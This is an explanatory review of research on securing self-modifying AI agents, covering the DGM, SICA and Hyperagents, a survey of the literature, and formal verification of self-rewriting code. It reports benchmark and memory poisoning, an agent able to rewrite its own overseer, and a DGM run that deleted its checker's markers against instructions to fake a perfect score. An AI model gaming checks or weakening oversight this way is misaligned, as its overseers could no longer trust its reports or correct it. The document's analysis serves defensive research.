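# Research on securing systems that can modify themselves

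## What a self-modifying system is and what it means to secure one

A self-modifying system is a computer system that makes lasting changes to its own code, instructions, memory or learned parameters. Theorists have written about such machines since the 1960s, and in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful. Engineers could build little of this until large language models could write code well enough to work on the programs around them. A language model becomes an agent when engineers wrap it in a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let it run commands and edit files until it finishes a task. The harness is itself made of code and text files, so an agent that can repair other people's software can usually repair or break its own harness too.

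Security engineers mostly protect software by choosing a version they trust and preventing anyone from changing it. This doesn't work for a system designed to change itself, so researchers are looking for other ways to secure such systems.

### Four kinds of self-modification

The definition covers only lasting changes, so a chatbot that corrects itself halfway through an answer and keeps nothing afterwards has not modified itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that find the same workaround for bypassing a permission check. The first agent gives an unsafe answer and retains nothing. The second stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later jobs. A model trained on those jobs may then learn the same workaround.

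Lasting changes come in four kinds. In the oldest, code rewrites its own instructions. A web browser's just-in-time compiler does this constantly, producing new machine instructions while a page runs and then executing them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an AI counterpart, the Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running (programmers call this monkey patching). In the second kind, a learner updates its parameters, as when a spam filter retrains every week on the messages its users flag. In the third, an agent leaves its model unchanged but stores memories and skills (notes and small scripts) that it loads again for similar jobs.

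The fourth kind of system edits its own updater, the part that proposes and builds changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes a clear case, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP takes its own source code as input and improves it, while the model's weights stay fixed.

A self-modifying system is recursive only if it edits its updater, the procedure it uses to change itself. A spam filter that retrains a thousand times is not recursive, because its last update follows the same procedure as its first. If a system changes its updater in one cycle, the next cycle works differently, and a fault in the updater can shape later changes that nobody has thought of yet.

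### State, updater and evaluator

For example, a company might use a coding agent to fix bugs in its products. The agent runs on a language model that the company rents and cannot alter. Its skill library is a folder of scripts and written advice from earlier repairs. The company measures the agent's performance with a test suite of 200 old bugs with known fixes. Every night an updater, made up of a prompt and a script, reads the day's logs and proposes a few changes to the agent. The updater is in the same code repository as everything else the agent can edit, so it can propose changes to itself.

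A small notation, adapted from Gong and colleagues, keeps the parts apart. The state of the system after *t* cycles is

Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ)

Here B is the machinery underneath (hardware, operating system, container), A is whatever the agent keeps as files (harness code, prompts, memories, skills), and θ is the model's parameters. U is the updater. J is the evaluator: the tests, judges and scores that decide which proposed changes the system keeps. One cycle has four steps, which follow the scheme of Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*:

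1. Diagnose: Uₜ reads the state Sₜ and recent experience Xₜ (logs, test results, user reports) and picks a weakness.
2. Propose: Uₜ writes a set of candidate changes, Dₜ.
3. Evaluate: Jₜ scores the candidates and selects one, Δₜ, or none.
4. Install: the system applies the winner, so that Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ), where F is the installation step.

A system is recursive when the selected change can also modify the updater, turning Uₜ into a different Uₜ₊₁. The evaluator J may change too, and is worth tracking separately because a sound evaluator can still reject bad changes proposed by a corrupted updater, while a corrupted evaluator accepts them.

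Pu and colleagues describe a coding agent, much like the company's, that keeps submitting patches without testing them. In the mildest variant, the updater adds an instruction to run the tests first, and only A changes. In a second variant, the updater revises the rule that selects which past repairs the agent learns from. In a third, it revises the procedure for revising that rule, so that it compares several candidate rules instead of making one adjustment based on failure counts.

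The two surveys disagree about which of these variants should be called "recursive". Gong and colleagues count any change to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates, which includes the second and third variants. Pu and colleagues count only the third, and only if the system then uses the revised procedure. Even Promptbreeder does not qualify by their standard, because it evolves task prompts and the "mutation prompts" that rewrite them, but the procedure that changes the mutation prompts stays fixed.

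For security the wider definition is the more useful one. Anybody who can bend the rule for choosing skills has a hand in every later skill, whether or not another editable level sits above it. (Readers of the originals should know that B means "inductive bias" in Pu and colleagues' equations, and that their U covers only the top level.)

### Three research agents

Most security experiments on recursive agents so far use three published systems. All three edit the harness and leave the model's weights unchanged, but they differ in how much of the updater and the evaluator the agent can access.

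The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber required with a benchmark test of each change. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, a command shell and a file editor, and it keeps every working version it produces in an archive. In each iteration, the system randomly draws a parent from the archive using a fixed formula. The formula gives each agent a weight of s × 1/(1 + n), where s rises with the agent's benchmark score and n is the number of its working children. The draw therefore favours high-scoring agents with few working children.

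A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's logs from a failed task and proposes one improvement, written as a software issue. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces the child. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then more if it does well, and joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent, and some weak versions had strong descendants.

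The DGM's updater is half editable. The agent that makes changes is also the thing being changed, while the diagnosing prompt, the archive, the parent formula and the benchmark stay as the researchers wrote them. Letting the editing agent change improved the results. Over 80 iterations, the DGM went from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. When Zhang and colleagues made the original agent do all the editing, the best score was 39.0%. The DGM matters here for its design, as its scores are out of date as a measure of ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that scored 78.3% on a selection from SWE-bench, though with a newer model.

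Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, open more to editing. Their agent, SICA, has no separate diagnosing model. After each round of benchmarks the loop picks the best version so far and tells it to look through the archive of earlier versions, think of an improvement and build it. "Best" means the highest value of

0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

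with cost and time capped at those limits, and with the total halved if the agent runs out of time. In a run of 15 iterations that cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

SICA starts with an overseer, a second language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can cancel its work. The overseer's code is part of the codebase that the agent edits, and Robeyns and colleagues state that the oversight mechanisms are open to self-improvement. An iteration that weakened the overseer would therefore be allowed. The same codebase also contains two of the four benchmarks in the main run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) also describes a committee of three language-model judges that reviews each change SICA proposes.

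The DGM's successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was designed to address a limitation of the DGM. The DGM's fixed diagnosing step works because fixing bugs and editing oneself are both coding, but an agent that gets better at grading mathematics does not thereby get better at rewriting its own program. Adding a second editor to modify the first leaves the same problem with the second. The new system therefore puts two parts into one program: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent's first instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The rest of the loop resembles the DGM's. The system uses a formula to draw a parent, whose meta agent reads the archive and past results and writes a child. The child then goes through the benchmark and enters the archive if it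 runs.

The strongest evidence that the updater itself improves comes from a transfer experiment. The researchers evolved hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences accept papers and designing reward functions for robots. They then tested the agents on a third task, grading olympiad mathematics, while keeping the meta agent fixed. Within 50 iterations, an evolved meta agent paired with a fresh task agent raised the grading score by 0.620. An evolved task agent with a fresh meta agent gained 0.100, and a fresh pair gained nothing. Part of the 0.620 gain is less impressive than it looks, since the fresh task agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format. Still, the evolved meta agent fixed this problem, while the fresh one mostly failed to.

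The hyperagents built a performance tracker and a persistent memory that their designers had not included. This complicates defense because the state A gained new storage after the designers had defined its contents.

| Part | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools, prompts, workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Deciding what to improve | Fixed prompt, separate model | Editable | Editable |
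| Choosing the parent | Fixed formula | Best version so far | Fixed formula in the main experiments |
| Benchmarks | Fixed | Two of four inside the agent's codebase | Fixed |

### The same loop inside a laboratory

A slower version of the cycle runs inside AI companies, where models write much of the code for their successors. Roesner and Kohno cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they say substantially writes its own later versions while people review the code, though they don't quantify its share. Robeyns and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose discoveries may speed up the training of the model it runs on.

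This laboratory loop modifies θ, which the three research agents never do. Its updater U consists of engineers and models, its evaluator J includes human reviewers, and one cycle can take months. Gong and colleagues use the term "loop closure" for how far a system runs all the steps without outside help, and by that measure the laboratory loop is still fairly open. But when a reviewer asks the current model to check the patch, part of J moves back inside the system. Robeyns and colleagues expect more risk once a system updates weights as well as harness code, and they consider human observation alone clearly inadequate in that case.

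### Integrity, threat models and the trusted base

Pu and colleagues take their definition of security from the US standards agency NIST. A system is secure if nobody without permission can read its secrets (confidentiality), alter the system or its data (integrity) or stop it from working (availability). Self-modification complicates integrity most. With ordinary software, an engineer can compare the fingerprint of the approved file with that of the file on the machine, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong. The company's repair agent has a new fingerprint after every successful night, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of a problem.

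Integrity then has to be judged by how each change was made and installed. The approved updater must have proposed the change, the approved evaluator must have run the approved tests on it, and the system must have installed exactly the bytes that passed. If this holds for every cycle back to a starting version that people checked, the present version has sound provenance even though nobody has read it in full. It may still be a bad version if the tests were poor.

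A claim that a self-modifying system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants and what the attacker can and cannot tamper with. In Roesner and Kohno's threat model, the attacker wants future versions of a coding agent to write vulnerable code on ordinary tasks. The attacker controls the benchmark the agent uses to improve itself, including the scoring, but cannot tamper with the starting agent, its harness or its model. With this access alone, Roesner and Kohno contaminated SICA and Hyperagents without altering either system's internal prompts.

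The result also points to a difficulty in writing threat models for self-modifying systems. The attacker cannot change the harness at first, but the updater can, and it reads what the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore influence the harness indirectly, so the threat model has to follow that influence through several cycles.

The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. Engineers try to keep it small because they have to get every part right. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar boundary for Hyperagents. The agent is not allowed to edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations or (in the main experiments) the parent formula, partly to stop it from gaming the evaluation. The earlier DGM paper suggests a related approach, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest.

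Whether a component is fixed is a separate question from whether it is trusted. A poisoned benchmark can stay fixed through every cycle and do damage precisely because nobody revises it. The safety case for SICA depends on its overseer, which the agent can rewrite. In all three agents, the language model is part of the trusted base. It stays fixed and everything depends on it, but nobody can read its weights the way an auditor reads code.

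### Where harm comes from

Harm to a self-modifying system can start with an outside attacker, who has no permission to change the system but can influence it through what it reads. Without logging in to anything, an attacker might send the repair company a bug report that is easiest to fix by switching off a security check. The agent makes the fix, the customer is happy, and the updater saves the fix as a skill.

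An insider has legitimate access. Suppose an engineer at the company uses it to delete the three tests that look for leaked passwords. The agent has not changed, so no alarm about it will sound. But the evaluator will then accept changes that leak passwords, and the updater may eventually propose one. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also less clear than usual here, because the updater has an insider's write permissions, and an outsider who can steer the updater can use them.

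A self-modifying system can also damage its own safeguards without an attacker, as the DGM did. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it ran on. When given a long input, the model sometimes made up tool calls and their results. To catch this, the harness logged a marker whenever a tool actually ran, and a hidden function checked for markers in the model's plain text, where any marker had to be fake.

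One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the logging code, against explicit instructions, so the checker detected no problem even though the model was still inventing tool calls. Another version, which addressed the actual fault, scored only 1.67 and so ranked lower. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could read the checking functions.

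The cycle selects for higher scores, and deleting the markers raised the score, so the episode requires no malice or intention to deceive. It is still a security problem because the next version inherits no working detector, and an outside attacker could later exploit that gap.

### Security, reliability and alignment

Reliability overlaps with security but is a separate subject. Pu and colleagues define it as dependable performance under specified conditions. If the repair agent learns a new way to edit Python files and gets worse at editing Java, that is a reliability failure, because every safeguard still works and nobody has gained power they should not have. The distinction depends on what broke, so an update that makes the agent skip the signature check on new skills is a security problem even if it happened by accident.

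Alignment concerns whether a system's objectives and behaviour respect the goals and values of the people it affects. A system can have either alignment or security without the other. An agent with good objectives may have an updater that outsiders can control, and a secure update process will preserve a bad objective from one version to the next. If the company rewards its agent for closing bug reports, the agent may learn to close them without fixing anything, even if every change comes from the right updater and passes the approved tests.

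## How much research exists and which gaps researchers name

More than a thousand recent papers deal with AI systems that improve themselves, and a fair number show attacks on agents that keep memories or skills. But very few test whether a system's protections still work after the system has rewritten its own updater and run the new one for several cycles.

### Counting the papers

The largest count is in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which collects 1,250 arXiv preprints from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves.

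| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improvement during use (outputs, memory, harness) | 393 |
| Training on self-generated data or rewards | 340 |
| Improving the evaluator | 318 |
| Automating AI research | 139 |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 |

Safety, theory and limits share the last row and together make up less than 5% of the collection, so security can only be part of that share.

The count of 60 probably understates the relevant work, though. The main search covered seven topics, including the theory and safety of recursive self-improvement but not agent security, so it would find a paper on poisoning an agent's memory only if the paper used the language of self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu also call their collection a sample rather than a census, and one person did the sorting.

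Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made a narrower count in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They searched titles and abstracts for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, and found 173 records up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 153 dated from 2026 and 106 from 1 September or later, so most were less than seven weeks old.

Pu and colleagues list where the 301 works in their survey appeared. Two thirds (198) are arXiv preprints, and another 70 come from the three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The list has no row for any computer security conference. It must be slightly wrong, because the survey cites the standard 2016 method for training models with differential privacy, which appeared at ACM CCS, a security conference. Even with a few misfiled papers, machine learning researchers write this literature mostly for each other.

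### What has been shown, and for which part of the system

Counting papers doesn't separate arguments from experiments, so the grid below sorts the research by which part of the system changes and what researchers have shown about it. Most of the entries come from the survey by Pu and colleagues, which covers attacks and safeguards in more detail than the other surveys.

| What changes | Argument | Attack | Defence | Repair |
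|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and prompts | Theory of self-rewriting agents since the Gödel machine | Poisoned benchmarks | Files the agent cannot edit; contracts checked before a change | Undoing a single change; one poisoned run cleaned by further evolution |
| Memories and skills | Proofs that hold if every source label is correct | At least nine poisoning attacks | Source labels, package scanners, access limits | Deletion tests, often with incomplete removal |
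| Parameters | Theory of training on generated data | Backdoors; covert sabotage of a successor's training | Fine-tuning methods that try to preserve safety | Unlearning, which further training can reverse |
| Updater | Conditional proofs about idealised agents | None that isolates the updater | Permission limits around the updater | None reported |

Research is concentrated on attacks on agents' memories and skills. These experiments are easy to run because the attacker needs only an agent that saves notes and a way to get text to it. Defences against these attacks exist too, but each works only under certain conditions. For example, PerMIT has a machine-checked proof that values from outside can't reach sensitive tools without an explicit endorsement. The proof assumes that source labels are correct, endorsements are sound, nobody can alter the storage, and displays show the user the true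 value.

The evidence is weakest on repair. Researchers have tested whether an agent can undo one change to its harness and whether it can forget a conversation on request. In the forgetting tests, the systems either left the information recoverable or deleted too much. Pu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of safety failures in self-evolving agents, which found little evidence of systems being repaired and then allowed to continue adapting. This gap matters in practice because a company that finds a poisoned skill in its repair agent wants to delete the skill, keep using the agent, and know that the fault won't return in a later version.

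The updater row is nearly empty. In the benchmark-poisoning experiment on Hyperagents, the documented damage was to the task agent's instructions, and Pu and colleagues point out that persistent contamination does not by itself show that the improvement procedure changed. SICA is harder to place because the same agent does the tasks and writes the edits, so a poisoned instruction may reach both roles. The defence system L3M checks permissions with the proof assistant Lean and requires someone other than the updater to control the evaluation criteria, but its designers don't offer a theorem that a whole session is safe.

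### Four fair comparisons out of 26

Pu and colleagues show how little is known about changed updaters by accurately citing figures from Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review of 114 studies. In that review, 90 studies call their own system recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim to improve an improvement procedure, and only 4 of the 26 compare the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points at matched budgets.

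Some of the other 22 do provide evidence. Three compare old and new updaters from the same start but don't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compare a run in which the updater is allowed to change with one in which it stays fixed, nine make some other comparison, and three make none. If the run with a changing updater does better, that shows that letting the updater change was useful over that run, but not that the later updater is better than the earlier one.

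The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let g(S, U) be the gain one can expect when updater U works on a system in state S. A later updater U′ is better at state S if

g(S, U′) > g(S, U)

An ordinary run never tests two updaters on the same state, because the state and the updater change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two states that both score zero. Any updater gains 0.1 from the first state and 0.8 from the second. In a run that moves from the first to the second, the later updater will gain 0.7 more than the earlier one, although the two are equally good. More data from the same kind of run can't fix this. Comparing the updaters requires giving each a copy of the same state.

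MetaRSI, one of the four, did this. Its developers improved one copy of a released system with the original updater and another with the revised updater, and measured gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points, respectively. STOP, the program that improves its own source code, is also one of the four, and its results were mixed.

The review covers evidence for improvement and does not count attacks or defences, but security research needs the same comparison. Suppose the repair company's agent stops leaking passwords a month after its updater rewrote itself. The new updater may be better at rejecting bad skills, or an engineer may have deleted the one bad skill that same week. To find out which, the company would have to run the old and new updaters from the same saved state, under the same attack. Pu and colleagues propose this experiment, with equal budgets and the same outside tests for both runs.

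Some of the review's other percentages are less reliable than these. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and where it disagreed with a human coder on a random sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In the full count, 60% of the 90 studies test their final system on tasks that played no part in selecting it, compared with 45% in the checked sample. The figure of 4 out of 26 is more reliable because a separate human coder assessed the updater comparisons, though the two codings agreed on the type of comparison only 81% of the time before reconciliation.

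### The gaps researchers name

In their survey, Pu and colleagues name the gap closest to security as defined here. They list six systems that reuse a revised updater, including the DGM, Hyperagents and MetaRSI. Researchers have mostly measured whether these systems got better at their tasks, and there is much less evidence on whether their protections held and whether people could still intervene. Pu and colleagues therefore call for security tests to be repeated after a revised updater has been in use. They also call for experiments that compare deleting a poisoned source with deleting everything derived from it, while checking that the system still works normally afterwards.

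Chen, Wang and Qu call "governance-grade" measurement of self-improvement the field's "most underpopulated niche". A rule against training loops that improve themselves beyond some limit would need such measurements, because a developer would have to show that its loop stays below the limit. A benchmark score doesn't show this, because it may rise when the model gets better, when somebody buys more computing time or when the updater improves, and only the last of these is recursive.

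The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. On 11 August 2026 it announced a project with the Future of Life Institute and an initial grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*). On its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, the institute promises risk thresholds that people can act on, procedures for monitoring and escalation, and risk management guidance written with developers.

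Krystal Jackson, who leads the project and used to work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has started a series of posts on thresholds. The first, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, covers how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same language model can run in a harness it cannot modify or in one that lets it rewrite its own overseer. The project still has to settle what counts as recursive self-improvement, so it is some way from producing an alarm that a company could install.

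The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes the broadest complaint. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about what recursive self-improvement would lead to. He describes a working group at an October 2026 event of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, which had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. Another condition was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes.

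Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they had different futures in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. Hardening computer systems is a sensible condition in the first case but does little in the last. This is one participant's account of one group, and most of it concerns losing control of AI rather than defending it from attackers. But it suggests that a threshold is hard to agree on because people first have to agree on what it should prevent.

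He also works out a small game that shows what the missing knowledge costs. Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a company a benefit of 1, and every project that starts costs both companies an expected damage of r. Whatever the other company does, starting changes a company's own result by 1 − r. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r. So there are three cases:

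- If r is below ½, both companies gain when both start.
- If r is between ½ and 1, each company does better by starting, but both would be better off if neither did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If r is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a selfish company.

The result changes again if the two risks don't add up, for example because either every such project is dangerous or none is. Then, if r is above 1, both companies starting can be a stable outcome, since each expects the other to start anyway. Determining which of these situations the real companies are in requires some estimate of r, and there is no accepted way to make one.

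### The case that the literature is not thin

Most of the relevant work may go by other names. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the results of their search for "recursive self-improvement" with 20 established works on self-improvement, including the DGM and Hyperagents. Only 2 of the 20 appeared in the results. Such a search would also miss papers on data poisoning, software updates or access control that never mention AI agents.

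Some of that older work carries over almost unchanged. Differential privacy is a good example. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases, and a number ε measures the possible leak, with smaller being better. (A second number, δ, allows for a small chance that the limit fails.) The leaks add up in a simple way:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

If a company retrains its model every week at ε = 0.1, its total ε after a year is at most 5.2, however much the model changes. Existing theory therefore provides a guarantee across many versions of a system that updates only its parameters. This guarantee assumes that each training run stays within a limit set in advance. If the updater can rewrite the training procedure, it can also change the amount of noise that provides the protection, so someone has to check the procedure again before relying on the total.

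The objection is strong for code, memory and parameters, where older fields often have tools that need some adapting. It is much weaker for the updater, because older methods tend to assume that the procedure for making changes does not itself change.

The other half of the objection is that the field is growing so fast that a gap named in July may have closed by November. There are some signs that the quality of the research is rising too. Among studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, 25% of the 64 from September 2026 onwards ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results, compared with 15% of the 26 earlier ones. These groups are small, so the difference could be chance.

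Published papers also don't cover what AI companies do internally. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an essay in which Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. A company in that position presumably protects the process somehow, but outsiders can study only what it publishes.

### Why the subject fell between fields

The simplest explanation is that until recently there was nothing to attack, and security researchers rarely study systems that don't exist.

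Once self-modifying systems existed, three bodies of research each covered part of the problem, according to Gong and colleagues. Surveys of self-improving AI explain how such systems work and develop. Surveys of agent security cover threats such as prompt injection, data poisoning and privacy leaks. Older theoretical work examines whether an agent that modifies itself will keep its objectives. The remaining question is how an unsafe change gets selected, survives later updates and reaches successors. Researchers can do good work on prompt injection without studying agents that modify themselves, and they can publish higher benchmark scores for self-improving agents without testing them against attacks.

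The experiments are also expensive. A fair security test would need to run the old and the new updater, each with and without an attack, and repeat each combination several times because the runs vary. One SICA run cost $7,000, so five repeats of all four combinations, or 20 runs, would cost about $140,000. This may partly explain why only 22% of the studies in the review by Chen, Zhu and Zheng report even two tested runs of the same loop.

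Security engineers have another reason to avoid the subject: they have mostly encountered self-modifying code in malware. In 1990, a virus called 1260 changed its decryption code with each infection, so scanners looking for a fixed sequence of bytes missed it. Later malware authors compressed or encrypted their programs and unpacked them in memory. Antivirus tools began flagging programs that write new instructions and then run them as suspicious. Since the early 2000s, several operating systems have been able to stop a program from executing memory that it can also write to. Browsers need exceptions to this restriction for their just-in-time compilers.

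Avoiding self-modification was the right lesson for most software, but it left the profession with many ways to detect or forbid self-modification and few ways to permit it safely. This habit may also have kept researchers away from self-improving AI, but that is an inference from the tools they built, and no one has measured it. A few researchers are exceptions and have proved properties of self-modifying machine code.

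The old defences don't help much with the new systems. When the company's repair agent changes itself, it saves a text file in a folder where it has permission to write. The processor never runs newly written memory, and a virus scanner registers only an ordinary edit to a script or a page of notes.

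## Verifying and confining code that rewrites itself

A mathematical proof about a program holds for every input, including those nobody tested. That makes proof attractive for a system whose later versions nobody will read in full. But Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007) point out in *Certified self-modifying code* that standard proof methods assume a program's code stays the same while it runs.

### Why ordinary proofs need fixed code

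Most proofs about programs use some form of Hoare logic, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Its basic statement is a triple,

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true afterwards. P and Q describe the memory, while C is a fixed text that stands outside it. Real processors have no such division. Instructions are numbers in the same memory as the data, and a program that writes to the right address can overwrite either.

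A five-instruction program shows what goes wrong. A is a register, T is a memory cell outside the program, and M[10] is the value at memory address 10.

| Address | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 10 | jump to 20 |
| 11 | stop |
| 20 | T := 12 × 12 |
| 21 | M[10] := "A := T" |
| 22 | jump to 10 |

The program does a calculation once and then replaces its own first instruction, at address 10, with one that loads the answer. The claim to prove is that A equals 144 whenever the program reaches address 11.

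A reader who treats the listing as fixed will conclude that the program loops through addresses 10, 20, 21 and 22 forever and never reaches 11. Any statement about an address the program never reaches counts as true, so the reader can then "prove" that A equals 7 at address 11. The real program does reach address 11, with 144 in A. Assuming that the code is fixed can therefore lead to proofs of false statements as well as failures to prove true ones.

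Shao and colleagues drop the assumption and treat code as ordinary data, so a proof can include facts about which instruction is at which address. The example then needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program arrives at address 10:

M[10] = "jump to 20", or (M[10] = "A := T" and T = 144)

The other four instructions must also be unchanged. The proof goes as follows:

1. At the start, address 10 holds the jump, so the left half of the invariant is true.
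2. The jump leads to address 20, which sets T to 144 and changes nothing else.
3. Instruction 21 writes to address 10 and nowhere else, and the number it writes really is the encoding of "A := T". T is still 144, so the right half of the invariant is true when the program jumps back.
4. The new instruction copies 144 into A, and the program moves on to address 11, as claimed.

Much of the difficulty is in proving that the code "changes nothing else". If T were the cell at address 22, step 2 would destroy the jump back. Separation logic handles this with the symbol ∗, where P ∗ R means that P and R are true of two parts of memory that don't overlap. Its frame rule states that if {P} C {Q} holds, so does {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}. Anything true of the memory that the code doesn't touch therefore stays true, and the prover has to show only once that the parts are separate.

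Shao and colleagues proved their method sound in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They also used the method to certify several examples that run on ordinary x86 processors.

The method works only if whoever writes the proof knows in advance which patches are possible, because the invariant has to describe every instruction that can ever be at address 10. This is a problem for AI agents. The company with the repair agent, for example, can't describe the scripts its updater will write next month.

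### A compiler that patches its own output

A just-in-time compiler produces much more varied code than the example, but the code follows a known pattern because a fixed generator writes all of it. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen (2010) proved such a compiler correct. The compiler accepts programs in a small language with eight instructions, enough to calculate a greatest common divisor.

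One version of the compiler translates code only when the program needs it. It first compiles each branch as two instructions that call the code generator. When the program takes the branch, the generator translates the missing piece and overwrites the two instructions with a direct jump. Both forms take up exactly five bytes, and the invariant for each of these slots has the same shape as the one above:

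slot = "call the generator for instruction p", or (slot = "jump to w" and the translation of p is at address w)

Myreen also had to deal with the instruction cache, a small, fast store where the processor keeps copies of instructions. After a patch, memory holds the new instruction, but the cache may still hold the old one, and the processor runs the cached copy. This would be harmless in the five-instruction program, since the processor would only repeat the calculation, but if the patch had closed a security hole, the hole would stay open until the cache received the new instruction.

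Myreen's model of the processor therefore has a memory *m* and a separate cache *i*. Programs read and write data in *m*, while the processor fetches instructions from *i*, or from *m* if the cache doesn't hold the address. Data counts as code if the cache represents it accurately. Before every instruction, the model may copy the contents of any set of addresses from *m* to *i*, or none. A real cache updates less erratically, so a proof that holds for every such update also covers the real cache.

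Intel's manual recommends storing the new code, then jumping before executing it, but is vague about which jumps are enough. Myreen assumed only that a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache.

| | Shao and colleagues | Myreen |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | MIPS and 16-bit x86 | 32-bit x86 |
| Programs proved | Small examples, some of which generate code | A complete just-in-time compiler |
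| Out-of-date cache | Ignored | Modelled |
| Guarantee | If the program finishes, the result is right | The program finishes with the right result |

The guarantee in the last column holds only if the input program stops and there is enough memory. It also depends on the accuracy of the processor model, which researchers tested extensively against real hardware, and it covers only a single thread. Letting the compiler patch its own output roughly doubled the length of the proof scripts, from 1,231 lines for a version that generates everything before it starts to 2,550.

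Later methods let engineers prove that code stays fixed instead of assuming it. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes Hoare triples with an added frame condition that lists everything the program may change. If the program's own bytes are not on the list, the proof has to show that they stay unchanged. Engineers have used this logic to prove 1,013 properties of a cryptographic library from Amazon, in 860,000 lines of proof.

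### Memory that is writable or executable but never both

Most software has no such proof, so operating systems confine it. They divide memory into pages and set whether each page can be read, written or executed. Under the W^X ("write xor execute") rule, no page is writable and executable at the same time. This blocks a classic attack in which somebody sends a program more text than it has room for, hides machine instructions in the text and makes the program jump to them. The page holding the text is writable and therefore not executable, so the processor stops the program.

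W^X limits where new code can come from but not what the code does. Attackers responded by chaining fragments of code already in executable pages, a technique called return-oriented programming.

A just-in-time compiler can follow the W^X rule by writing its code to a page, asking the operating system to make the page executable and read-only, and only then running it. Myreen's compiler instead keeps its generated code in memory that is both writable and executable, and page permissions never change in its model of the processor. To run it under W^X, somebody would have to model the system call that changes permissions and extend the proof. The incremental version would also need to switch permissions back and forth every time it patched a branch.

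Page permissions don't affect the repair agent's file edits, but the company can apply the same idea to processes and folders. The process that writes new skills would have no permission to run them, and the process that runs skills could not write to their folder. A skill could then never rewrite itself during a job, and every change would have to go through an installation step, where the company can check it.

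### Sending a proof along with the code

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula, at first with Peter Lee, proposed a check that suits code nobody has seen before. They called it proof-carrying code, and it works in three steps:

1. The owner of a machine publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory addresses that outside code may use.
2. The author of a program writes a proof that the program obeys the policy and sends both.
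3. The machine works out, from the program it received, exactly what needs proving, and checks the proof against that.

The program's author needs no credentials. If an attacker changes the program in transit, the machine rejects it unless the proof still holds for the changed program, in which case that program is safe too. A signature shows who approved a program but not what it does. Nobody has to list the possible patches in advance, because each patch comes with its own proof.

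This makes the idea attractive for code written by AI. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. His argument relies on the checker being small and itself verified.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses an admission check for small programs that users load into it through a system called eBPF, mostly for networking and monitoring. Before a program runs, a component called the verifier follows every path through it and checks that it uses memory safely and always terminates. Programs that pass go through a just-in-time compiler and then run inside the kernel.

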